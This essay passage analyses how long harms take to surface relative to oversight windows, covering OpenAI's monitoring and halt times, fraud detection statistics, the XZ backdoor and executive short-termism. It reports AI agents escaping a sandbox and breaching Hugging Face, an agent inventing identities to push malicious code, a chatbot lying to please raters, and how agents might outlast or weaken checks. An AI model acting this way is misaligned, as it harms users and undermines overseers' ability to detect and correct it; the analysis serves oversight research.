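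Fraud takes longer to detect further up the hierarchy. The median was eight months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Times on Jaques's scale also lengthen with rank, and ACFE found this pattern without using his interviews. The causes may differ, though, because Jaques was interested in honest work of slightly poor quality, whereas 89 percent of the frauds involved some concealment, and executives have more power to conceal what they do.

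Continuous monitoring is the fastest way to find a fraud. Frauds found through surveillance had lasted a median of six months, and those found through automated transaction monitoring had lasted seven. The median was 12 months for management reviews and internal audits, and 18 for external audits. But the two fastest methods each caught at most 5 percent of cases, while tips exposed 43 percent. More than half of the tips came from employees, and most of the rest came from customers, vendors and anonymous sources. Organisations with a formal channel for tips took a median of 11 months to detect a fraud, compared with 17 months for those without one.

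Because tips are important, an AI agent that works alone is harder to oversee. A dishonest buyer has colleagues who may wonder about an invoice, but at the retailer only the agent handled the backups, so nobody else could report that the tests had stopped.

These figures cover only frauds that investigators know about. In the survey for ACFE's *Report to the Nations* (2026), each examiner described the largest case he or she had recently investigated, and only completed investigations with an identified perpetrator counted. Leaving out undiscovered frauds makes the typical lag look too short, but asking for the largest case probably has the opposite effect, since larger frauds tend to have lasted longer.

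Employers have become faster at finding fraud, but the improvement has stalled. Claims Journal's *Occupational Fraud Costing U.S. Organizations 7% of Revenues, Examiners Report* (2008) reports that the typical fraud in ACFE's 2008 survey, which covered only American organisations, had lasted two years. The median fell to 18 months in 2016 and 12 months in 2022, and has stayed there in both surveys since.

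### The windows that apply to AI agents

Nobody publishes a comparable table of detection lags for AI agents, but developers publish some figures on evaluation windows and a few detection times from individual incidents.

An agent's work is first scored in training, one episode at a time. An episode is usually one attempt at one task, so it has no standard length. The developer's staff can also monitor behaviour over longer periods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misaligned behaviour from one training step to the next, which can reveal a habit that forms over many episodes.

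The next windows are the tests before a model goes into use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before employees can use a model for practical work, and another before its release to the public. OpenAI doesn't say how long either review lasts. Many of the tests are fixed sets of tasks, and OpenAI says it is still expanding its coverage of longer interactions. A model could presumably pass without anyone having watched it run a retailer's software for a month.

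Live monitoring has the shortest published windows. OpenAI described an expanded monitoring system on October 29, 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains how it works for the company's most advanced training runs and for employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up context. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

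OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the time limits for what happens next. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November OpenAI added Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop the job. If the first check catches a harmful act, these limits together allow about an hour and a half between the act and a halt.

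The monitors were faster in one real incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet in September. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI also replayed the records of a July incident through the monitors. In that incident, agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the monitors had not been running during the July evaluations. Outside testers have found gaps in this kind of monitoring.

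In code review, the window runs from when an agent proposes a change to a program until a reviewer accepts it, so the reviewer judges the change before it is in ordinary use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites two cases in which a single change got past ordinary controls and did great harm, though nobody was trying to deceive a reviewer. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

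Later audits can take months. *Lessons from External Review* is an audit of Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, according to one report on METR's figures, they grow by nearly 80 percent during a review of that length. The reviewers also asked how long such an argument stays valid. Google assumes in its documentation that if one model remains below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests will too.

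An audit also needs unaltered records. In September, OpenAI recommended that developers keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage that prevents later changes, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. With such records, an overseer can re-examine an act long after it passed the first check, which the retailer could not have done from monthly totals alone.

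The typical run, such as the 45-second median turn in Claude Code, is much shorter than most of these windows, but the rare long runs matter more for oversight. In the July incident, more than 30 hours passed between OpenAI's agents leaving the sandbox and breaching Hugging Face.

### Fast agents and slow harm

An agent can do much more work between checks than a person could in the same time. An agent that does five hours of human work in ten minutes would do 15 hours of work in half an hour, or about two working days. In the hour and a half that OpenAI's limits allow, it would do 45 hours, more than a working week. A slower agent can also do more than its overseer can review if the checks are far apart. Working day and night at five times human speed, the retailer's agent would do about 3,600 hours of work between monthly reviews, nearly two working years. The head of engineering could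 read only a small part of it.

AI monitors can keep up with that volume. OpenAI estimates that they use roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models they watch. But people still make many of the final decisions, and they do not get faster. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that pressure to work faster reduces scrutiny. They add that AI-written safety documents may look coherent even when nobody has understood the system they describe.

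Speed reduces how far ahead an agent's plans reach in clock time. If the retailer's agent planned a full working week of its own activity at five times human speed, the plan would cover only eight hours of clock time. To plan past the next monthly review, it would have to account for nearly two working years of its own actions, plus anything other people did in the meantime. Speed lets an agent do more before a check, but it doesn't help the agent predict what will happen afterwards.

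The comparison in the first premise therefore has to be in calendar time, and it depends on which check an agent would have to outlast. A one-hour planning horizon extends past a 30-minute monitoring interval, but that gives the agent little advantage if a later check can draw on the same transcript. To keep a harmful act hidden, the agent would have to get past every check that could still reveal it, including an audit three months later or a customer complaint. Judging by the fraud figures, this can take a year or more, though those frauds were committed by people, who leave different traces and have colleagues who may report them.

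A quick halt also does nothing about harm that no one has noticed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. OpenAI's monitors look for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox does something forbidden at a definite moment. The retailer's agent, by contrast, broke no rule that a monitor would obviously check when it stopped testing backups, and the immediate result was a small saving.

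Repetition gives overseers more chances to notice a slow harm. Outside its most sensitive workloads, OpenAI first screens activity with inexpensive classifiers, then sends the AI reviewer a random 5 percent of what they pass. Suppose the retailer had the same arrangement and its agent skipped a weekly backup test 35 times between March and November. If each week were sampled independently, the chance that at least one omission reached the reviewer would be 83 percent. The reviewer would then have to recognise the missing test as a problem, even though every backup still appeared to be in order that week.

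## When harm comes after the check

The second premise is that some courses of action look good within the evaluation window but do harm after it, as neglecting the backups did. Two invented plans help show what kind of agent would choose such a course. Plan A earns 10 a month indefinitely. Plan B earns 12 a month for twelve months, then loses 200 in month 13 and earns nothing more.

| Total after | Plan A | Plan B |
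|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 36 |
| 12 months | 120 | 144 |
| 13 months | 130 | −56 |
| 24 months | 240 | −56 |

At a three-month review, B is ahead by 6. If the overseer waits a full year before judging, B's lead grows to 24. The overseer will also be more confident in the result, because random variation matters less over a longer period. If each month's earnings vary independently by the same amount, B's lead is twice as large relative to the noise after 12 months as after three. Lengthening the window therefore makes the harmful plan look better until month 13, when the window includes the loss and the verdict reverses.

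Unlike a window that ends on a fixed date, a gradual discount still gives some weight to later losses. Suppose an agent counts all future earnings from both plans and multiplies them by γ for every month of delay. Plan A is then worth 10/(1 − γ), and plan B is worth 12(1 − γ¹²)/(1 − γ) − 200γ¹². The two are equal when γ is about 0.75, an effective horizon of only four months, and at any higher γ the agent prefers A. At 0.75, the loss keeps only about 3 percent of its weight after 12 months, but that and the income B gives up afterwards are enough to cancel B's small monthly advantage. An agent with a four-month effective horizon could therefore avoid a loss that a 12-month review would miss, provided the loss counts in its score.

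### Three routes to delayed harm

An agent with a short goal horizon chooses B because it gives the loss no weight. If it wants only the best result at the 12-month review, B is better by 24. Better forecasting would not change its choice, since the agent could predict the loss to the day and still choose B, as a manager about to change jobs might.

An agent with a long goal horizon counts month 13, so it chooses B only if it gains from what follows. By the end of that month, B has left the overseer 186 worse off than A would have. An agent that cares about the overseer's earnings as much as the overseer does, but also has some private use for the consequences of B, would have to value that use at more than 186, and this threshold rises by 10 every month. An agent indifferent to the overseer's earnings would need only a slight benefit. Training may or may not give an agent anything to gain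 from B. If it doesn't, looking further ahead makes the agent safer. A far-sighted agent that shares the overseer's aims chooses A, even though it looks like the worse performer at every review for a year.

If overseers replace agents that look worse, selection can spread plan B even among agents that do no planning. Suppose the retailer runs ten agents with fixed habits, five following A and five following B. Every three months it replaces the two lowest earners with copies of the highest. Seven agents follow B after the first review, nine after the second and all ten after the third, in month nine. The first losses arrive in month 13. The retailer acted sensibly on correct figures at every review.

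*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a similar effect in real learning systems. The researchers trained agents with a discount factor of zero, which should make them optimise only for the immediate reward. Each agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, in which cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next, so these agents should never have cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Agents then often learned to cooperate. The outer loop compared results over many rounds, so it favoured agents whose actions increased later rewards, even though the training inside the loop used only the immediate reward.

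In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made recommendation systems change their users' interests sooner and by a larger amount. These environments were small, artificial, and built to reward influencing the future. The results are still good evidence that a developer can't tell from the discount factor alone how far ahead a system's habits will produce rewards.

Training can also favour delayed harm when people, or models standing in for them, give ratings too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise simulated shoppers. A larger model played the shopper, chose a product and rated the service. Liang and colleagues also calculated a score for how well the outcome served the shopper: −1 if the product lacked a required feature, zero if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

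When shoppers rated the service right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models on offer had 8K screens, when neither did. When shoppers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the service, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. The chatbot's ability to plan was the same in both versions, so the early ratings caused the difference. The chatbot could tell customers what they wanted to hear without considering what would happen after delivery.

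The retailer's case suggested that an agent can cause harm after the evaluation window without planning that far ahead, and that it needs a longer horizon only to use the delay deliberately. Extending an agent's goal horizon would therefore make a careless agent with good aims notice the loss in month 13, but it could also give an agent with bad aims a reason to wait for that loss.

### Delayed costs in software projects

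*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but a 30 percent rise in warnings from automated code checks and a 42 percent rise in code complexity lasted. A manager who reviewed the tool after one month would have seen a large benefit and little of the harm to code quality.

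The projects only partly resemble plan B, since they slowed down but did not collapse. He and colleagues estimate that more complex code reduces later output, but that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed. They suggest that some developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

Agents that work more autonomously leave similar problems behind. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found lasting increases in warnings and complexity even in projects that already used AI tools and gained hardly any speed from adding agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared projects that had saved written instructions for their AI tools alongside the code with projects that had not. Agents sped up development in both groups. But among projects that had not used AI tools before, complexity rose by 53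 percent without instructions and 27 percent with them. An overseer who checked only the pace of work would have missed this difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may not be the cause, because teams that write them may be more disciplined in other ways.

Nobody needs to suppose that these tools planned anything. They produced code that worked for the task at hand, and developers kept it.

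### What makes a delay dangerous

Delayed harm often does little damage. Suppose the overseer could repair the damage in month 13 for less than 14, instead of losing 200, and then switch to plan A. Plan B would still have been the better choice, because its lead at the end of that month would more than cover the repair. Delay is dangerous when the harm is irreversible, when the overseer can't trace the harm to its cause, or when the agent has gained power over later checks.

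When harm is reversible, an overseer can discover it late and still undo it. If the retailer had kept a second copy of its order database elsewhere, it would have lost a day or two to the failure in November and learned that the tests were missing. Because it had no second copy, it learned this too late to save the data, though it could still prevent a repetition.

Even that benefit depends on tracing the harm to plan B. An overseer who blames the loss of 200 on bad luck may start plan B again, losing 56 in every 13-month cycle when plan A would have earned 130. After three cycles, plan B would have lost 168, while plan A would have earned 390.

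Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent-written code can make later work more likely to fail, a harm that would be hard to trace. They removed working parts from existing programs and had AI agents write replacements. The agents' versions and the human originals passed the same tests. The researchers then gave agents a further task that built on one version or the other. Success rates were usually lower on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where agents succeeded with only one of the two versions, they succeeded with the human one 64 percent of the time.

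Standard measures of code quality mostly did not explain the difference. The best clues were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a manager would be unlikely to look for months later. Four of the 16 combinations of model and test set showed no loss or a gain, and newer models may do better. But small defects can accumulate. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones, and the share of tests passed fell from 80 to 38 percent. When a program fails after that many changes, the overseer has dozens of possible causes to consider.

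Power over later checks is different because it lets an agent lengthen the detection lag. After a year of plan B, an overseer pleased with the 144 might move to reviews every two years, or let the agent prepare its own accounts. The loss in month 13 would then go unseen for longer. Each good review before the loss makes the overseer more likely to relax the checks like this, so an agent can use early reviews to weaken later ones.

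### XZ Utils

People have used this strategy, for example against XZ Utils, a file-compression tool that many versions of the Linux operating system depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send improvements, and in February 2024 Tan inserted a backdoor, hidden code that would have let an attacker take control of affected servers. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’* (2026) reports that the person behind the name is still unknown. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

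| Date | What happened | What overseers could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to early 2022 | Tan sends small patches | Harmless, useful work |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown accounts complain about slow progress and call for a new maintainer | Impatient users |
| December 2022 | Tan starts changing the code directly | A helper with a year of good work |
| March 2023 | Tan builds a release and redirects automated bug reports | A co-maintainer taking over chores |
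| February 23 to 24, 2024 | Tan adds the backdoor and publishes a release containing it | New test files of a familiar kind |
| March 4 to 9, 2024 | Testing tools report errors, and Tan publishes a supposed fix | A bug and a quick repair |
| March 28, 2024 | Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reports the backdoor | The attack |

Closer review in the first two years would probably not have helped. After the attack, Collin reread Tan's changes one by one. In notes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind XZ, he approved nearly all the changes from before 2024. Some had ordinary mistakes, which he or Tan had since corrected. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) count only eight malicious changes, all made in 2024, and find that Tan contributed more to documentation and translations than to the program itself. One possible exception is a June 2023 change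 from another little-known account, which the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether it was a genuine improvement. Otherwise, early reviewers approved the work because it was good, and each approval gave Tan more authority.

Reviewers had nothing to find until February 2024, and even then the public repository contained only part of the backdoor. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains in *xz backdoor* that the code that activated it was never in the repository, only in the release packages that Tan had built and signed. The part in the repository was in test files, and a compression project normally has many test files that no human can read.

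By then Tan also had considerable influence over how problems would be reported and disclosed. Since November 2022, bug reports had gone to an address that Tan shared with Collin, and since March 2023, Google's automated testing service had sent its findings to Tan. Collin recalls that he thought people who found a security flaw should keep it private for 21 to 30 days, but that Tan wanted to keep the limit at 90. In March 2024, testing tools began to report errors that Tan had caused and was also responsible for explaining. Tan blamed something else, published a misleading fix and replaced the backdoor with a version that avoided the errors.

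Freund, who was outside the project and was not reviewing XZ, found the backdoor 34 days after Tan had added it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins on a test system used too much computing power and that a testing tool was reporting errors. A login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8, and he traced the delay to the backdoor. The Intercept (2024) describes the find as inadvertent.

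That is quick compared with the 12-month median for detecting workplace fraud, but the discovery owed a lot to luck, and a faster backdoor might have stayed hidden much longer. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Distributors could return to an older version of XZ. Red Hat, one of the largest distributors, was due to publish a new version of its system a month later. If the backdoor had reached working servers through that release, removing it would not have undone whatever an intruder had already stolen or installed. Even with the early discovery, Collin had to recheck almost three years of changes, and clean releases appeared only on May 29.

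Of the three routes to delayed harm, only deliberate use of the delay fits this case. Tan had direct access to the code for nearly 14 months before adding the backdoor, and somebody interested only in passing the next review would have had no reason to wait that long. The accounts that pressed Collin to hand over control in 2022 were probably fakes created for the purpose, which suggests that the deception had begun by then, rather than that an honest contributor later turned bad or lost control of the account. Freund also thought a stolen account less likely than Tan's direct involvement, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes with others over several weeks.

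The affair also shows how easily a long plan can fail. On February 29, 2024, five days after the first release with the backdoor, a developer proposed removing XZ from another Linux component that the attack needed. The developer only wanted to reduce the component's dependencies, and its maintainers accepted the change on March 5. After more than two years of preparation by the attacker, the change would have stopped the attack from working on future systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that news of the change made the attacker hurry.

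Attempts of this kind have continued. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026) reports that the technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation has seen fake accounts endorse bad changes to other projects. The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the British government institute, describes an AI agent that invented several identities during a July 2026 test to press a real project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt took at most four days, and the maintainer refused.

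## Delayed consequences in firms and investment funds

Owners of firms faced the delayed harm described in the second premise long before AI developers did. A new drug or factory may take a decade to pay for itself, and the chief executive who approves it may leave long before then. The spending lowers this year's profit, but a successor gets the gain. Managers who expect to leave soon, or whom owners judge on short-term results, therefore have a reason to cut spending that pays off later, which management researchers call the horizon problem. Jaques's scale assigned the longest tasks to the heads of large firms, but many of them leave before the results arrive.

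Economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent. Here, "manager" means a person and "agent" still means an AI system.

### Research spending before a departure

Research spending is an obvious place to look for the problem, because American accounting rules generally make firms deduct it from profit in the year it occurs. A manager who cancels a research project therefore raises that year's profit by the full amount saved. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that research spending fell in chief executives' last years in office.

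Contracts with a fixed end date give a cleaner test, because a bad final year can't have caused the chief executive's departure. A study of such contracts, reported in strategy+business, found that investment fell by 8 percent in the second-to-last year and by another 9 percent in the last, about 16 percent in total. In a five-year contract, chief executives spent 20 percent more on capital projects in the first year than in the last. The study controlled for factors including the executive's age, the firm's size and its investment opportunities.

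Other researchers have found no such cuts, or the opposite. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy expected executives to reduce investment before leaving, because bonuses depended heavily on accounting profit and many investments would pay off only after the executive had gone. But their paper *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in executives' final years. *CEO horizon problem and characteristics of board of directors and compensation committee* (Liu and Liu, 2020) reviews several more studies that found no decline. For the cuts that do occur, it cites Murphy and Zimmerman's explanation that firms in trouble spend less on research and are also more likely to change their chief executive.

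Boards may be part of the reason for the mixed results. Liu and Liu cite a 2004 study by Cheng, who found that as chief executives approached retirement, boards gave them more stock options when research spending rose and fewer when it fell. There was no such link for executives without a horizon problem. In Liu and Liu's own data, 13,606 yearly records from large American firms between 1998 and 2011, retiring chief executives were more likely to cut research if they had more power over the board or its directors had served for a long time. So managers may still be tempted to cut research even if the average effect is small. Some boards anticipate this and pay them not to, which they can do because research spending appears in the accounts.

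That visibility raises the question of why a board would let a retiring manager cut research. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, suggest that the cuts may protect shareholders. Suppose a chief executive learns privately that a new drug will not work. Ending the project would reveal the bad news and lower the share price, so an executive about to sell shares and retire may keep paying for it. A larger research programme makes this concealment more profitable, so shareholders may prefer a smaller one in the executive's last years.

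Ramanan and Gong illustrate this with the drug company Eli Lilly, whose research spending fell from 20.75 percent of revenue in 2005 to 18.76 percent in 2007, when its chief executive retired, and rose to 21.13 percent under his successor. One company is weak evidence, and the ratio also depends on sales. But in their model, a fall in research spending before a retirement could be either the delayed harm itself or a defence against a different delayed harm.

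### What finance executives admit

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives, about a third of them at a conference in November 2003, and interviewed 20 in depth. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said they would give up some long-term value to make profits smoother from one period to the next. Later writers often quote this as the share who would do so to hit a profit target, but separate questions covered profit targets.

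To hit a target, 80 percent of the executives surveyed said their firm might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it might delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Only 8 percent said it would change accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The retailer's agent made that kind of decision when it stopped testing the backups.

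Graham and colleagues also described a project that would return 16 percent to a firm whose cost of capital was 12 percent. Stock analysts expected the firm to earn $1.90 per share that quarter, and the project would lower earnings by ten cents per share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80 percent |
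| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59 percent |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55 percent |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52 percent |

The chance falls by 21 percentage points when the project would make the firm miss a target it would otherwise hit. The last row is odd because a firm already 50 cents short will miss its target with or without the project. Graham and colleagues had expected more managers to go ahead in that case. Apparently many managers dislike reporting a lower profit even then.

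The value lost is modest. If the project lasted one year, each $100 invested would return $116, which is worth $103.57 today at 12 percent, so refusing it costs $3.57. The executives described their sacrifices as small or moderate, and most believed they were making the right choice, given how severely the stock market reacts to a missed target. Only about one in ten of those approached answered the survey, and hypothetical answers may differ from real decisions, though few people have a reason to exaggerate how much value they would destroy.

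Executives wanted to hit targets more to protect their careers than to earn bonuses. More than three-quarters agreed that concern for a manager's reputation outside the firm was part of the reason, and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

### When shares become free to sell

Surveys and spending records leave the cause uncertain, because a board may choose short-term pay for a firm that already has few good long-term projects. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) addresses this problem by using the timing of chief executives' pay. Firms often pay them in shares and options that they cannot sell or exercise until they "vest". Boards usually set the vesting dates several years ahead, so the amount that vests in a given quarter is unlikely to reflect the firm's prospects in that quarter, but it gives the chief executive a reason to want a high share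 price at that time.

When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold $140,000 more of their shares, 16 percent above the average. Growth in research and capital spending fell by an annualised 0.2 percent of the firm's total assets, or 11 percent of the average investment rate. In those quarters, firms were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts and to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. Executives' sales were concentrated just after the optimistic forecasts.

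Pay seems to have caused the cuts in investment, but the cuts may not have been harmful. Chief executives may tend to invest too much, in which case a temporary focus on the share price would stop some wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues tested this indirectly. A drive for efficiency should also have lowered other costs, but they found no such change. The link between vesting and cuts was generally weaker among younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, and in firms with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. Both results fit short-sightedness better than efficiency. The results also held when the researchers used only shares and options granted at least two years earlier, which makes it less likely that boards had timed the vesting for quarters with few investment opportunities.

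None of these tests measures what the abandoned projects would have earned. Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even when researchers have established what caused a manager's action, it is hard to show that the action erodes long-term value.

### Inflated profits that fool nobody

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that concern for the share price can make managers short-sighted even if investors are fully rational and nobody is fooled. Some economists had doubted this. They reasoned that if investors understand a firm, cutting useful spending will lower its share price, so a manager who wants a high price should leave the spending alone. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-sightedness arises when managers own too little stock, receive bonuses for accounting profit or misunderstand the market.

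In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a random part that disappears after a year. Investors see only the total and use it to estimate the lasting part. The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by b, for instance by spending less on looking after clients, but this costs the firm c(b) next year. The first dollar costs 1 + r next year, where r is the return that investors require, and each further dollar costs more. The firm is therefore worth most when b is zero.

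The manager sells a fraction π of his or her shares at this year's price and keeps the rest. When reported earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their forecast for every later year by some fraction α of a dollar, and the share price rises by α/r. The manager therefore borrows until

1 + πα/r = (1 − π) c′(b) / (1 + r)

where c′(b) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. The left side is the manager's gain from one more dollar now, including the higher price for the shares sold. The right side is the loss next year on the shares the manager keeps. Suppose r is 10 percent, the manager sells 10 percent of the shares and α is 0.2. The left side is then 1.2, and c′(b) is 1.2 × 1.1/0.9, or about 1.47. The manager gives up $1.47 next year for the last dollar this year, although anything above $1.10 harms the firm.

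Investors can do the same calculation, so they expect earnings to include b and subtract it, which makes the share price right on average. But if a manager stopped borrowing, investors would still subtract b and conclude that the firm was doing badly. Every manager therefore keeps borrowing, and every year the firm also pays for the previous year's borrowing. Since that cost is larger than b, reported earnings end up lower than if nobody had inflated them.

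An overseer who knows that an agent is flattering its figures could be in the same position as these investors. Subtracting a standard amount corrects the estimate but leaves the incentive in place. To remove it, the overseer would have to observe the borrowing or stop rewarding the figure. The model applies only to spending that outsiders can't identify, and Stein expects managers to be least likely to cut spending on factories and equipment, which is easy to see in the accounts. Studies based on accounting data may therefore miss the worst cases. Cuts to backup tests or customer care would be much harder to find.

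Other arguments that short-termism is overstated come from the stock market. Share prices tend to rise when firms outside the oil industry announce more investment, and investors have paid high prices for young biotechnology companies that were losing money. Jensen took both as evidence that investors don't punish long-term spending. Stein replied that if managers accept only projects returning more than 47 percent, as in the example above, every accepted project is good news, so the share price will rise even though managers have rejected many worthwhile projects. As for the biotechnology companies, a start-up's current profits reveal little about its future, so α is low and its managers gain little by inflating those profits.

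Stein's reply shows that the market evidence is compatible with short-sighted managers, but not how many there are. The vesting study and the survey are better evidence of how common they are. Both suggest that many managers give up later value, usually in small amounts, because they are judged on near-term results.

### A clean record without skill

Investment funds can hide much larger losses. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, usually charge an annual fee of 1 to 2 percent of the money they manage and keep 20 percent of any gains above an agreed benchmark. Many do not disclose what they own, so investors have to judge a manager by past returns. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) examines how much those returns can prove about the manager.

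Suppose a manager with no skill runs a fund of $100 million and wants to beat safe government bonds by 10 percent every year. The manager sells options that will pay their buyers $110 million in total if share prices fall below a certain level by a certain date. If the chance of this is 1 in 11, a fair price for the options is $10 million. The fund now has $110 million, exactly enough to pay the buyers. If share prices stay above that level, the fund keeps the money. Otherwise it loses everything. Ignoring interest, the average result is $110 million × 10/11, or $100 million, so the manager has added no value. The options can expire within a day, so the fund can hold bonds for the rest of the year.

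In ten years out of eleven, investors see a return 10 percent above bonds. The chance of seeing that return every year is 1/1.1, or 0.91, over one year, 0.62 over five years and 0.39 over ten. Foster and Young prove more generally that an unskilled manager can copy any series of returns above the benchmark with a probability of at least one divided by the series' total growth relative to the benchmark. The manager doesn't need to know how a skilled rival earned those returns.

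A long record is therefore weak evidence of skill. Suppose one manager in ten has real skill and beats the benchmark by 10 percent every year, while the other nine use the options. After ten years, a manager who has beaten the benchmark every year has only a 22 percent chance of being skilled, up from 10 percent at the start. It would take 46 such years to reach 90 percent, which is longer than most careers. Smaller advantages are easier to fake. A manager using the options to fake a 2 percent annual advantage would have an 82 percent chance of succeeding every year for a decade.

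When the retailer's agent skipped the backup tests, it was also, in effect, selling insurance against a rare disaster. If the chance of a storage failure were 5 percent a year, the agent would have a 60 percent chance of reporting good results for ten years. The loss in the invented plan B always arrives in month 13, but losses from the options or the untested backups could come at any time, so no review date is late enough to guarantee that they have appeared.

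Foster and Young also note that investors lose the same amount whether a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in a strategy that has only been lucky so far. In the backups example, too, the loss doesn't depend on motive.

### Why changing the fees doesn't help

Foster and Young examine four ways of restructuring the fees. The most common is the high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. This doesn't hinder the unskilled manager, whose fund rises every year until it collapses.

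A second option is to postpone the whole bonus for ten years. With bonds returning 5 percent and a 2 percent yearly management fee, a $100 million fund that survived would have grown to $352 million, and the manager's bonus would be $43 million. The working paper calls this the expected bonus, but the manager receives it only if the fund survives. Since the chance of survival is 39 percent, the expected bonus is about $17 million. Management fees add another $24 million on average, for a total of $41 million. The expected total would be about the same with yearly bonuses, because a longer wait makes collapse more likely but proportionally increases the bonus if the fund survives.

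Third, investors could make the manager put personal money into the fund. The bet is fair, so it doesn't change the expected value of that money, and the manager still earns the fees. The manager could also cancel the risk with private trades.

A penalty makes the manager lose money in a crash, but one large enough to deter unskilled managers also deters skilled ones. Suppose the manager must deposit $10 million for ten years and forfeits it if the fund fails. An unskilled manager has a 39 percent chance of earning the fee and a 61 percent chance of losing the deposit, so the job is worth taking only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. A skilled manager could instead invest the $10 million privately and, by beating the benchmark for ten years, make an extra $15.9 million, so they would also refuse a smaller fee.

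*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), the published version of the argument, also applies the result to clawbacks, which let a firm recover bonuses it has already paid. Even if a clawback recovered every past bonus after a crash, the manager would have a 39 percent chance of keeping the money, the same as with a postponed bonus. Foster and Young conclude that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, and that postponement and clawbacks need to be combined with disclosure of what managers own and how they invest. An investor who could see the options would know about the possible $110 million payout on the day of the sale, without waiting for share prices to fall. The investor would still have to recognise the risk, which a manager can spread over many trades that look harmless.

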